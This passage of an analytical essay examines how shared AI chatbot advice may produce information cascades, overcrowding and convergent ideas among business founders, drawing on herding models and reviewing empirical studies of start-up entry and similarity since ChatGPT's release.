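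Lu and colleagues expect founders who monitor their own thinking to be better at checking whether AI suggestions widen their options. Other people may not act on what a model tells them. In an experiment with 572 people, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), talking to ChatGPT-5.5 or to another person didn't change how participants divided a possible £97 prize between themselves and a charity. But founders may be easier to influence, because someone who doesn't know which markets are profitable has more to learn from a model than someone deciding how generous to be.

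Perhaps the most useful difference is that founders can look for competitors before they invest, while the players in most of these games had to choose at the same time. If the twenty potential tutors decide one after another, and each can see who has already opened, the sixth can stay out.

This works only if new firms become visible quickly. Suppose the twenty decide at an even pace over a year, and a tutor becomes visible three months after committing money. By the time the fifth tutor is visible, another five have committed, and the town has ten. If the delay were one month, it would have six or seven. If a news story or a new model prompted all twenty to ask for advice in the same week, they would all commit before any of them could see the others.

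## When founders also copy one another

A founder who sees three new cleaning firms open in town learns that there is less room for a fourth, but also that three people who had probably looked into the market thought it was worth entering. Economists have mostly studied the second lesson by itself, using models in which the value of a choice doesn't depend on how many people make it. In these models, a crowd can copy a few early mistakes even if everyone reasons well.

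### How a cascade starts

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 diners choosing one after another between restaurants A and B. General opinion favours A by 51% to 49%. Each diner also has an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the diner whose tip favours A chooses first.

The second diner sees someone pick A, which cancels out her own tip for B, so she goes by general opinion and picks A too. She would have picked A whatever her tip, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 people end up at A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better. If the second diner had followed her own tip, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after that.

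Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch developed a similar model the same year in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). Suppose founders decide one at a time whether to enter a trade that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time and sees what earlier founders did but not why.

The first founder follows her own evidence. The second can infer that evidence from her choice, and he makes the same choice if his own evidence agrees. If his evidence disagrees, the two pieces cancel out and leave him undecided. We assume that undecided founders follow their own evidence.

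If the first two founders both enter, the odds that the trade is good are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84.5%. If the third founder's own evidence is unfavourable, her estimate falls only to 70%, so she still enters. Her decision therefore reveals nothing new, and everyone after her enters for the same reason. This is an information cascade, a run of identical choices in which people follow their predecessors and ignore what they privately know. If the first two founders had made opposite choices, the third would have been in the same position as the first. A cascade therefore starts as soon as one choice leads the other by two.

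Each pair of founders is right together with probability 0.49 and wrong together with probability 0.09. Otherwise they differ, and the process starts again. The chance that the cascade is wrong is therefore

0.09/(0.49 + 0.09) = 15.5%

After ten founders have chosen, a cascade has started 98.7% of the time, and the thousandth founder is no better informed than the third. If founders could see one another's evidence, they would keep learning. The majority of 21 such pieces of evidence points the wrong way less than 3% of the time.

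The 15.5% figure depends on what undecided people do. In the 1992 paper they toss a coin, which raises the figure to 24.7%, because a second founder who enters on a coin toss looks like someone with favourable evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, point out that overconfidence can therefore help. People who trust their own evidence too much act on it more often, so later founders learn more from their choices. This may benefit later founders even though overconfident founders lose money in entry experiments.

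Better information can also make the group less accurate. Suppose everyone knows that the first founder's evidence is right 71% of the time, while everyone else's is still right 70% of the time. Every later founder then defers to the first, so the whole group is wrong 29% of the time instead of 15.5%. A public forecast with the same small advantage would have the same effect. The judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduced the influence of the most senior.

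A cascade rests on so little evidence that a small piece of news can break it. One unfavourable public report, no more reliable than a single founder's evidence, would lower the estimate from 84.5% back to 70%. The next founder with unfavourable evidence would then be undecided and stay out.

### Cascades in the laboratory

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested the model by having people guess in turn which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each person saw one private draw from the urn and heard the earlier guesses. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible.

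People didn't follow the theory exactly, though. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, reports that in Anderson and Holt's experiment, more than a quarter of the participants whose own draw contradicted a cascade went against it. So did nearly 5% of those whose draw agreed with it.

That experiment had only six decisions in a row. Goeree and colleagues ran 322 sequences of 20 or 40 decisions. A cascade started in every sequence, but only 25 had one that lasted to the end. In the rest, cascades broke and often formed again. When someone broke a cascade, their own draw had contradicted it 84% of the time, so later participants could learn about that draw from the break. Cascades that reversed direction mostly switched from the wrong answer to the right one.

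People may even follow others too little. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 such experiments and found that the average player went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. It also found that when following others paid best, players earned 53% of what they could have, only slightly more than if they had chosen at random. In a comment on the paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) object that Weizsäcker estimated the reliability of the evidence even though the true values were known, which could make players look less rational than they were.

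In the founders' example, the third founder's odds are 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1, so a threshold of 2 to 1 would be just low enough for the cascade to happen. Her odds would drop below that threshold if she suspected that one of the first two founders had made a mistake.

In a field experiment in restaurants, Cai, Chen and Fang's *Observational Learning* found that showing customers which five dishes were most popular raised demand for those dishes by 13% to 18%. A dish doesn't usually taste worse because others have ordered it, but each new founder in a popular trade earns less.

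These results suggest that a lasting, unanimous run is unlikely as long as founders have different evidence, but a shared advisor could make one more likely. Suppose a cascade is wrong, and private evidence is right two thirds of the time, as in Anderson and Holt's experiment. If founders broke cascades at the same rates as people in that experiment, about 18% of those with separate evidence would break this one, compared with about 5% if a model had given them all the same wrong answer. The chance that ten founders in a row would all follow the cascade would rise from about 13% to 60%.

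### Adding a shared AI signal

*AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) extends the 1992 model to include AI advice. With probability λ, the next person to decide is an AI user, who sees the same signal as every other AI user. Otherwise, the person has fresh private evidence. The AI signal is right with probability q_A and the private evidence with probability q_I. Others see each person's choice but not which kind of evidence that person had.

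A run of identical choices could now reflect either several independent judgments or one AI answer repeated several times. Observers therefore have to judge both whether the trade is good and what advice people have been getting from the AI. In the long run, everyone still settles on one choice, and how often that choice is wrong depends on which of three ranges the AI's accuracy falls in.

If the AI is less accurate than private evidence, its users soon stop relying on it. Suppose the first founder enters and the second, who uses the AI, gets an unfavourable signal. The second founder can infer that the first didn't use the AI, because the same signal would have kept her out. The first founder must have had favourable private evidence, which is more reliable than the AI's signal, so the second founder enters too. To everyone else, the second entry looks like independent confirmation of the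 first.

Any number of such AI users makes wrong cascades more likely if undecided founders follow their own evidence. If undecided founders toss a coin instead, a few AI users can help by making runs of the same choice less convincing, so that other founders rely on their own evidence for longer. Once more than half of founders use the AI, wrong cascades are more common whichever rule undecided founders follow.

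If the AI is more accurate than private evidence, the first founder's decision is slightly more reliable on average than a private judgment, because that founder may have used the AI. Every founder without AI therefore copies it immediately. Only an AI user whose advice contradicts that decision will choose differently, and that choice reveals the AI's advice to everyone. This can happen after any number of founders have made the same choice.

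What happens next depends on whether the AI's signal outweighs two pieces of private evidence that contradict it, namely the first founder's and the next founder's own. It does if q_A is higher than

q_I²/[q_I² + (1 − q_I)²]

which is 84.5% when private evidence is right 70% of the time. Above that level, nobody's private evidence can change the outcome. Everyone follows the AI, so the probability of a wrong cascade equals the AI's error rate, 1 − q_A. This doesn't depend on how many people use the AI, which affects only how quickly its signal becomes known. Even if one founder in ten consults the model, the other nine end up following it.

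When the AI is right between 70% and 84.5% of the time, private evidence can still overturn its answer. The table shows how often Wang's model produces a wrong cascade when one founder in ten uses the AI and private evidence is right 70% of the time.

| Accuracy of the AI | Chance of a wrong cascade |
|---|---|
| No AI | 15.5% |
| 71% | 17.9% |
| 73% | 17.0% |
| 74% | 19.3% |
| 80% | 15.6% |
| 84% | 12.0% |
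| 85% | 15.0% |
| 90% | 10.0% |

Improving the AI's accuracy from 84% to 85% makes the group less accurate. At 84%, a founder whose evidence contradicts the AI's answer still acts on that evidence after the first founder has done the same, and the group can learn from that. At 85%, the same founder defers to the AI. The group's error rate jumps by 3.8 percentage points at the exact threshold between the two, so the AI has to reach about 88% before the group is as accurate as it was just below the threshold. A smaller jump occurs between 73% and 74%.

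In this example, an AI that is right between 71% and 80% of the time is more accurate than any one founder's judgment but makes the group less accurate than it would be without AI. As in the hiring theorem, an advisor can be worth following for each person but bad for the group. Here, though, not every founder has to consult the AI for this to happen, because founders can copy someone who does.

The model makes two assumptions that matter for founders. It assumes that people know how accurate the AI is and how many others use it, and that there is no congestion, so the thousandth person to enter earns as much as the first.

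### Discounting a repeated opinion

Founders who know that others may have asked the same model should treat a run of new firms as weaker evidence of a good market. Wang calls this the echo-discount effect. Suppose five people choose a trade without seeing one another's choices, and both private evidence and the AI are right 70% of the time. If all five choose cleaning, the probability that cleaning is the better choice depends on whether they relied on their own evidence or on the same AI.

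| How the five people decided | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|
| Each used private evidence | 98.6% |
| Each had a 50% chance of using the AI | 90% |
| All used the same AI | 70% |

Correlation neglect means treating repeated information as if each repetition were new evidence. In the last case, someone who did this would be 98.6% sure of something that has only a 70% chance of being true.

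Cascade experiments offer some evidence against this kind of neglect. In *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues had participants state in turn what they thought a good was worth, after seeing a private signal and the earlier statements. Each statement already reflected the ones before it, so people who treated them all as separate evidence would have counted the early signals many times. The results instead fitted overconfidence, in which people give their own signal too much weight. Weizsäcker similarly found that people follow others too rarely.

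That is somewhat reassuring, but the repetition in that experiment was easier to notice than the repetition founders face. Participants knew that the others had seen the same earlier statements. A founder who sees five new cleaning firms doesn't know whether their owners asked ChatGPT. Players in Ezaki and colleagues' traffic game couldn't tell whether AI agents made up a quarter or three quarters of their group. So even founders who understand the problem might discount the repetition by the wrong amount.

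Founders could also discount other firms' choices too much. If they assume that chatbot advice led to every run of new firms, they will ignore real evidence from people who spent months studying the market. It would help to know how each owner chose the trade, which founders can sometimes find out by asking.

### Crowding as a brake on copying

Each firm that enters a market makes entry less attractive to the next founder. *Congested Observational Learning* (Eyster, Galeotti and colleagues, 2014) adds this effect to the cascade model and gives market entry as one example. In the model, people choose between two options, one of which is better, and the payoff from either option falls with the number of people who have already chosen it.

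Suppose one of two trades, cleaning or catering, earns a founder $50,000 a year more than the other before counting rivals, and each firm already in a trade costs a new one there $6,000 a year. Each founder has private evidence about which trade is better, and that evidence is right 70% of the time. The first two founders choose cleaning. A third founder whose evidence favours catering still sees a 70% chance that cleaning is better, so she expects it to earn her $20,000 a year more before counting rivals (0.7 × $50,000 − 0.3 × $50,000). The two existing cleaning firms would cost her only $12,000 a year, so she opens a cleaning firm too.

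A fourth founder with the same evidence would lose $18,000 to rivals in cleaning but would still choose it. A fifth would lose $24,000 there, so he would choose catering. If his evidence had favoured cleaning, he would have thought cleaning worth about $43,000 more and chosen it despite the four rivals. His choice therefore reveals his evidence, and the founders start learning again.

When crowding can lower payoffs enough, as in this example, it always ends a run eventually. It can also make people much better informed in the long run. When private evidence is right two thirds of the time and crowding doesn't affect payoffs, the group's confidence in either option can never exceed 80%. Eyster and colleagues calculate that if each earlier person who chose an option lowers its payoff by a tenth of the gap between the better and the worse option, the group ends up more than 96% confident in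 one of them. If each person lowers it by a hundredth of the gap, the figure is 99.6%, but learning takes longer because more people have to crowd in before anyone switches.

The group can still stop learning before it is certain. People may keep switching between the two options only because one or the other has become crowded, and then nobody can tell from their choices which is better. Founders could alternate between cleaning and catering for years, which would prevent severe crowding but wouldn't show anyone which trade has better prospects.

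Crowding also does less to discourage copying if its effect depends only on the share of people who chose an option. When the loss from crowding is proportional to that share and never exceeds the gap between the two options, a run of people making the same choice can continue forever. Crowding discourages founders even less when they copy people in other towns. Someone in Leeds who copies a successful dog-grooming van in Bristol loses no customers to it, so a fashion can spread across the country unchecked. Crowding starts only when several people in Leeds copy the same van.

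Two experiments that Eyster and colleagues cite provide evidence that crowding affects copying in practice. In an internet experiment by Drehmann and colleagues (2007), congestion costs modestly shortened runs of identical choices. In a laboratory experiment by Owens (2010), people responded strongly when others' choices lowered or raised their payoff.

The brake is weaker in real markets than in the model, where people care only about those who chose before them. A founder also loses customers to firms that open later, so someone who starts the first firm in a fashionable trade such as cleaning may do well for a few months and badly once imitators arrive. Early founders may not allow for this, since Drehmann and colleagues found that people behaved much as if they ignored the effect of later choices. Delays before new firms become visible, as with the tutors in the previous section, weaken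 the brake further.

Crowding also stops entry only when the market reaches the size founders believe it can support, and they may be wrong. Suppose everyone in a town believes that a lone cleaner would earn $70,000 a year and that each rival would reduce that by $5,000. If their current jobs pay $40,000, they will keep entering until there are seven cleaners. If a lone cleaner would really earn only $55,000, the market has room for four, and the seven will earn $25,000 each. A shared advisor that overstates earnings would cause this overcrowding even if founders could count their rivals perfectly. To discover the error, they would need to see what existing cleaners earn or how empty their calendars are.

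### When the model learns from the crowd

Popular choices can also influence the advice later models give. Founders write about their businesses, journalists report on trends, and developers train later models partly on that text. If a model recommends online shops and many people open them, the next model may be trained on much more text about online shops and recommend them more often.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study this kind of feedback. In their model, people estimate an unknown quantity by repeatedly averaging what others think. An AI system trains on those beliefs and feeds a single answer back to everyone. In each period, the AI's new answer is

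ρ × (its old answer) + (1 − ρ) × (a weighted average of current beliefs)

so a low ρ means fast updating. People then move part of the way towards the AI's answer. Everyone eventually agrees, and the question is how far the shared belief is from the average of what people originally knew.

Suppose two thirds of founders run popular types of business and one third run unusual ones. Each founder is five times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. They all want to know what a typical small business earns, and their individual estimates are equally reliable, so the larger group's estimates should count for 67% of the final belief. Without AI, they count for 76%, because people in that group mostly hear from one another.

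Now add an AI with ρ = 0.2, and let everyone give it a weight of 30%. If its training data represent the two groups in proportion to their size, the larger group's influence falls to 71%, so the AI corrects part of the bias. If 90% of the data come from the larger group, its influence rises to 83%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that training data make learning worse whenever the larger group's share of them exceeds

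π²/(π² + 1)

where π is the size of the larger group relative to the smaller. With one group twice as large, the limit is 80%.

A developer doesn't know exactly who talks to whom or how much each group relies on AI. The paper's main result is that some choices of training weights still improve learning across a whole range of these conditions if the AI updates slowly enough. If it updates too fast, essentially none do, because the AI keeps retraining on beliefs it has just influenced.

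Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, ask when an error in such a loop dies out and when it grows. In their model, people get a share μ of their information from AI and the rest from one another. Sharing multiplies errors by α, and people correct or forget a fraction δ of them in each period. If everyone starts with the same error and nobody filters the AI's output, it dies out when

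(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ)α + μ] < 1

With μ = 0.3 and α = 1.5, errors grow if people correct 20% of them but die out if they correct 30%. So an inflated claim about car detailing earnings could spread or fade depending on how many people check it.

Both models describe beliefs, not markets, so applying them to business recommendations is an inference. For founders, the most likely problem is that an AI model treats popularity as evidence of profitability. A thousand posts about starting an online shop show that many people have started one, but they are weak evidence of what the shops earn, particularly if owners whose shops fail write about them less. When the AI's advice has caused the popularity, the posts provide even less independent evidence, and the AI cannot easily detect this.

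Crowding should limit this loop, since people in an overfull trade eventually earn less and some of them complain online. But the text the model learns from may take years to reflect this, and the model may keep recommending the trade in the meantime. Updating the model slowly protects it from learning its own opinions but lengthens this delay. To avoid this conflict, an advisor could slowly update its estimates of which trades are profitable, using evidence such as tax records that doesn't depend on what people write. It could still check how many firms have opened in the founder's town every time someone asks.

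Acemoglu and colleagues also find that specialised systems, each trained on people with first-hand knowledge of one topic, improve learning on every topic even when they update quickly. Replacing them with a single general system makes learning worse on at least one topic. A trade association's advisor, trained on what cleaners know about cleaning in their own town, would be one such system. It might also be the first to receive reports that the town's cleaners can't find any more customers, though the association's members would have a reason to say so even when there was room for more cleaners.

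## New ventures since ChatGPT: number and similarity

People have started more businesses since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, at least in fields where AI can do much of the work. Two studies of the same website reach opposite conclusions about whether the new ventures are also more alike. Shared AI advice may have contributed to the growth in number and to any increase in similarity, but its effect is hard to isolate because the models that recommend a business can also write its code, website and advertisements.

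### More firms, most of them small

In the United States, the number of new firms has grown faster in industries that rely more on tasks people give to AI. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, measured this exposure with Anthropic's data on how often Claude users ask for help with each of about 19,000 work tasks. From these data they calculated a score for each of 923 occupations. An industry's exposure is the average score across its workforce:

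Σ (occupation's share of the industry's jobs) × (occupation's score)

A difference-in-differences analysis compared how start-up formation changed in high- and low-exposure industries. After ChatGPT's release, start-up formation rose by 20% in the high-exposure industries relative to the low-exposure ones. The gap was statistically significant from early 2023 and kept growing, which suggests that AI did more than speed up the founding of firms that people would have started anyway.

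The Claude data come from December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. If a wave of new firms in an industry increased the use of Claude for that industry's tasks, the exposure score would partly reflect the entry it is meant to explain. This is probably not a serious problem, because the score ranks industries similarly to two older measures of exposure, with correlations of 0.7 and 0.8.

We can't tell from a relative increase of 20% how many more people became founders. Suppose each group of industries had 100 new firms a year before ChatGPT. If the numbers rose to 130 in the exposed group and 108 in the other, the exposed group would have about 20% more new firms, and the total would rise by 19%. If they changed to 110 and 92, the gap would still be about 20%, but the total would rise by only 1%, because most of the difference would come from founders switching industries.

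The comparison could also miss some effects of advice. People rarely use Claude for cleaning tasks, so house cleaning probably counts as a low-exposure industry. If chatbot advice led thousands of people to start cleaning businesses, the measured gap between high- and low-exposure industries would shrink.

Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, compared neighbourhoods in China instead of industries. They mapped more than 12 million firms registered between 2021 and 2024 to 166,156 cells of about 5 square kilometres each. They counted a cell as high-AI if someone there had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019. After ChatGPT's release, high-AI cells gained about five more new firms per quarter than other cells in the same city. That adds up to about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6% of all new firms in the country.

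The comparison is within cities, so a subsidy or slump that affected a whole city can't explain the difference. The effect also largely vanished when Cai and colleagues replaced AI patents with other patents, so it doesn't just reflect a general talent for invention. But some founders may have opened in a high-AI cell instead of a neighbouring one, in which case the 6% overstates the number of additional firms.

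All of the increase came from firms with registered capital below 1 million yuan, while fewer large firms opened. The biggest gains were in sectors that can easily use AI, such as retail, business services and online platforms. Entry into construction and manufacturing fell slightly. In high-AI areas, a smaller share of founders had started another firm in the previous three years, which fits the idea that AI helps people who lack experience.

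Venture capitalists have also moved towards making more and smaller investments. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, compared investors by how much they had previously invested in markets exposed to AI, defining a market as one industry in one US state. After ChatGPT's release, investors with more exposure made 7% more investments, but their average initial funding fell by 12%. The number of new start-ups in exposed markets rose by 6%. Existing start-ups there cut staff, but hiring by the new ones largely offset these cuts.

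Entry has grown most visibly in software. Product Hunt is a website where people post new digital products for users to vote on. In *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Cao and Bhatia (2025) found that first launches there rose 42% in categories with high AI use relative to other categories. The increase was twice as large among founders without managerial experience as among those with it.

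Kim, Kang and Song (2026), in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, counted 29,326 launches on the site in 2022 and 41,169 in 2023, an increase of 40%. By 2025 the rate of launches was nearly double that of 2022. Solo launches grew much faster than team launches.

Growth came later on Apple's App Store. The number of new apps per year fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% in 2025, according to Sensor Tower figures in Tilley (2026), *The Vibe Coding Effect*. In the first quarter of 2026 there were 235,800 new apps, 84% more than a year earlier. TechSpot (2026) reports almost 560,000 for the first half of the year, which implies more than 320,000 in the second quarter. The likely cause is vibe coding, in which people build software by describing it to an AI model. Easier coding could produce this surge even if nobody had asked a model what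 to build.

### How the new ventures are doing

None of these counts shows excess entry in either sense. The closest evidence on overcrowding is about employees. Bena and colleagues estimate that new start-ups exposed to AI have 25% fewer employees than they otherwise would. But there are more of these firms, so total employment in new firms in exposed industries rose by 7%. Average pay there rose by 5%, which would be surprising if most of these markets were badly overcrowded, though the firms may simply have hired more skilled people. The pay figure also doesn't show what the founders earned.

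There is little evidence on whether these ventures survive, partly because not enough time has passed. The Chinese registration data and Bena and colleagues' detailed industry data both end in 2024, so they cover at most about the first two years of any firm founded after ChatGPT's release.

Kim and colleagues checked whether founders on Product Hunt posted an update about their product within 12 months of launching it. Among solo founders' products, the share without an update rose from 95.1% to 97%, more than twice the increase for teams. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards quick experiments. However, a missing update is a weak sign of failure, because nearly everyone on the site launches once and never returns.

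The extra solo founders also rarely reached the top of the site's daily rankings. Teams' share of the top ten products rose from 50% to 53% after ChatGPT's release, even though their share of all launches fell.

Cao and Bhatia similarly found that AI had almost no average effect on whether ventures raised venture capital, though founders with technical experience did benefit. Funding was rare to begin with. *PHBench* (2026) reports that only 0.78% of the launches that Product Hunt featured in 2023 led within 18 months to a Series A round, usually a company's first large investment from venture capitalists. A small business can do well without a Series A round, so this measures rapid growth more than survival.

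*Scale, Concentration, and Entry Timing in the Shopify App Ecosystem* (2026) tracks apps until they disappear from Shopify, a platform for online shops. Other companies sell these apps to add features to the platform. New app listings rose after 2022, and exits were frequent. A statistical model using only information from an app's first 26 weeks predicted fairly well whether the app would be gone within two years. Given one app that left and one that stayed, the model rated the one that left as riskier 81% of the time. Fast early growth in installations was the best sign that an app would last. Founders can therefore often tell within six months that a product is in trouble, although they have already paid to build it by then.

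Some evidence also suggests that similar rivals reduce the gains from using AI. Impink and Wright, in *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with open AI tools?*, compared software start-ups that used generative AI in open product development with similar ones that didn't. Those using AI raised about 15% less funding, and the gap was especially large in competitive markets where many similar firms had adopted AI. But start-ups aiming at broad markets raised roughly 30% more if they adopted the technology within six months of its release.

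We would expect this if an advantage shrinks as rivals acquire it. But start-ups chose whether to use AI, and matching can't remove every difference between those that did and those that didn't. A start-up may also raise less money because AI has reduced how much it needs.

### Two answers from Product Hunt

In *Does generative AI make startup ideas alike?*, Cheng and Gao (2026) analysed 291,314 launches on Product Hunt. According to Lu and colleagues' review, start-up ideas became more similar after ChatGPT's release, and the share of distinctive launches fell from 25% to 16%. The change was largest in categories where AI could more easily help people come up with ideas.

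Kim and colleagues found the opposite in their sample of 160,143 launches. Products became more distinctive after ChatGPT's release, especially those from solo founders.

The two samples cover different launches. Kim and colleagues' data run from 2019 to the end of July 2025, by which time Product Hunt had hosted just over 315,000 products in total. Cheng and Gao's much larger sample must therefore include many launches from before 2019, some from after July 2025, or some that Kim and colleagues didn't count.

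The measures probably matter more. Kim and colleagues used the tags attached to each product, such as "sales" or "finance". If k products launched on the same day have exactly the same combination of tags, each gets a distinctiveness score of

−ln k

A product scores 0, the highest possible value, if its combination is unique, and −1.39 if it is one of four products with the same combination. After ChatGPT's release, solo founders' average score rose by 0.036 more than teams' did. The typical number of products sharing a combination therefore fell by about 3.5% more for solo founders, a small change.

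This measure can't detect copies launched on different days. Suppose 30 people launch nearly identical apps for taking meeting notes, one on each day of a month. If no other product uses the same tags on those days, all 30 get the highest score. Comparing products across the whole month would show that each app has 29 near-copies.

Tags can also make ordinary products look unusual. A to-do list tagged "productivity" and "artificial intelligence" has a rarer combination than one tagged only "productivity", but customers may use the two in the same way. As more founders add the AI tag, the combination becomes common and the apparent gain disappears. Kim and colleagues write that the gains in distinctiveness gradually fade, but in their yearly estimates the advantage of solo founders over teams grew from 0.028 in 2023 to 0.037 in 2024 and stayed at 0.037 in 2025. Any fading must therefore have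 affected solo founders and teams alike.

Kim and colleagues found that this score rose even though the number of launches grew, which by itself would tend to lower it. If twice as many people launch products each day and choose tags the same way as before, more products will share each combination of tags.

The same growth could explain Cheng and Gao's result. Suppose a launch counts as distinctive if no other launch in the same period closely resembles it, and any two launches have the same small chance p of resembling each other. With N launches, the distinctive share is about

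e^(−pN)

If this share starts at 25%, a 32% increase in launches lowers it to 16%, even if people keep choosing ideas exactly as before. Launches actually increased by 40% in 2023. Growth in launches could also explain the larger fall in categories where AI helps with ideas, because these may be much the same categories in which Cao and Bhatia found the largest growth.

Lu and colleagues don't report how Cheng and Gao defined a distinctive launch or whether they adjusted for growth in the number of launches, so it's unclear whether this explanation applies. If they did adjust for growth, their result is the best field evidence that founders' ideas have converged. Otherwise, the products may have become more crowded only because there are more of them.

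The number of distinctive products can also rise while their share falls. As a rough illustration, applying Cheng and Gao's percentages to Kim and colleagues' counts gives about 7,300 distinctive launches in 2022 and 9,400 in 2025. Customers would have more unusual products to choose from, while the number of ordinary ones would have more than doubled, from about 22,000 to 49,000. The crowding would hurt the founders of the ordinary products.

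### Y Combinator companies

Y Combinator is an American accelerator that invests in start-ups in groups called batches. FundingWatcher's *YC batches got twice as likely to repeat an earlier YC company* (2026) compared 6,142 Y Combinator companies. FundingWatcher first used an AI model, gpt-5-mini, to summarise what each company sells, to whom and how, based mainly on the company's website. It then used an embedding model to measure how similar the summaries were.

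Each company was compared with 500 randomly chosen companies from earlier batches to find its closest match. A similarity of 0.80 roughly means that two companies sell the same category of product, and at 0.85 a reader would call them competitors. The table shows the share of companies with a match at each level.

| Batch | Same product category | Competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 2013 to 2019 | 18.3% | 5.6% |
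| Summer 2022 | 27.4% | 8.8% |
| Winter 2023 | 32.1% | 11.5% |
| Summer 2024 | 32.8% | 10.6% |
| Summer 2025 | 46.5% | 16.5% |
| Spring 2026 | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| Summer 2026 | 34.7% | 10.3% |

The fixed sample of 500 keeps the growing number of past companies from inflating the result. When FundingWatcher instead compared each company with all earlier ones, the share with a match rose from 23.5% in summer 2013 to 89.1% in summer 2025, largely because the later companies were compared with ten times as many others.

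About a third of the increase from 18.3% to 46.5% had happened by summer 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Something else must have started the trend, though AI may have accelerated it. The drop in summer 2026 returned the share to about its winter 2025 level, but one batch is not enough to show that the trend has reversed.

The study's main limitation is that it uses companies' current websites, not the ones they had when Y Combinator funded them. Sendbird and Netomi, both from the winter 2016 batch, look nearly identical because both now sell AI customer support, but they may have been quite different in 2016. A new company can therefore match an older one that only recently moved into the same business.

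FundingWatcher tried to check for this by reversing the comparison. Companies from 2013 to 2019 had a match among later companies 18.8% of the time and among earlier companies 18.3% of the time. If many of them had since moved into businesses that are popular today, we might expect them to resemble later companies more. But the earlier companies could have made the same move, which would raise both figures. Archived copies of the original websites would allow a better test.

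A startup can also resemble an older company without competing with it. Kimono Labs, from 2014, and Dashblock, from 2019, both offered to turn websites into data sources for other programs. If the older company has closed by the time the newer one opens, they don't compete for customers, though the newer one may repeat a mistake. Similar companies in the same batch compete more directly. Avoca and Sameday, both from the winter 2023 batch, sell AI agents to trades and service businesses.

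### Other possible causes

Shared advice is one of several possible causes of these changes. AI made it cheaper to start a firm, and it created a technological opportunity that many people noticed at once. Investors may also have come to prefer AI companies, or founders may have copied one another. Descriptions of different products can also sound alike if people use AI to write them. The table shows whether each study can exclude these other causes as the full explanation of its main result.

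| | Cheaper entry | New technology | Investor taste | Imitation | AI-written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bena and colleagues | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Cai and colleagues | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Gupta and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cao and Bhatia | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| FundingWatcher | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |

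Cheng and Gao's result, as Lu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't rule out any of the five explanations. Shared suggestions could explain why ideas converged most in the categories where AI helps people come up with them, but these may also be the categories where AI makes products cheapest to build and easiest to describe.

Cheaper entry is the hardest explanation to rule out, since most of these researchers propose it as the main reason for the rise in new firms. It can also make ventures more alike even without AI advice. If AI cuts the cost of building a simple app by 90% and the cost of opening a bakery by 5%, some people who would have opened bakeries, bicycle shops or language schools will build simple apps instead. FundingWatcher's fixed sample removes the effect of having more ventures, but not the effect of this shift towards products that have become cheap to make.

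A new technology can have the same effect. Once language models could hold a phone conversation, many founders could see for themselves that plumbers might pay for an AI receptionist. Bena and colleagues found that a growing share of start-ups in exposed industries sell new AI products, rather than only using AI to run an ordinary business. In Y Combinator's spring 2026 batch, 46 of the 195 companies belong to a single chain of AI agent and automation companies, each closely similar to at least one other.

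One way to distinguish the effect of a new technology from that of shared advice would be to leave out every company that sells AI. A new technology would mostly affect the companies that build products with it. If chatbots give founders the same ideas, cleaning firms and pet shops should also have become more alike.

Investor taste matters most for the Y Combinator results, because the accelerator chooses every company in a batch. Its batches could have become more alike even if its applicants hadn't. It also advises the companies it funds, so they share a human advisor.

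Investors are a less likely explanation for the rise in new firms overall. Bena and colleagues found more entry in regions with little venture capital, and in China the effect was strongest among firms that needed less outside finance. Founders can launch a product on Product Hunt without an investor, although some launch there to attract one.

None of the studies can rule out imitation. FundingWatcher found that, from 2014 to summer 2024, a company's closest match in the previous batch was about as similar to it as its closest match among 500 random companies. FundingWatcher had expected companies to resemble the batch just before theirs, because founders talk to one another.

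But every previous batch had fewer than 400 companies, and some had fewer than 100. A smaller group offers fewer chances of a close match, so an equally close match suggests that companies did resemble the previous batch more than average. They may have copied it, or both batches may have responded to the same trend.

AI-written descriptions could affect any measure of similarity based on text, though they can't explain why the number of firms rose. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) tested the effect of wording by rewriting product ideas from people and from GPT-4 in a single style. Between 80% and 90% of the difference in similarity remained, so GPT-4's ideas were more alike in content as well as in wording.

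That result applies to ideas the model produced. Many founders on Product Hunt may bring their own idea and use AI only for the text, in which case wording could account for much more of the similarity. Kim and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using tags. FundingWatcher reduces it by summarising every company in the same neutral format, but if a company's website describes its product only in vague marketing phrases, the summary will probably be vague too.

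### Data that could isolate shared advice

Measuring the effect of shared advice requires a situation in which the advice changes while the other effects of AI stay the same. None of the entry studies above has this. They compare industries, places or investors with different exposure to AI as a whole, so their results combine the effects of advice, lower coding costs and new technology.

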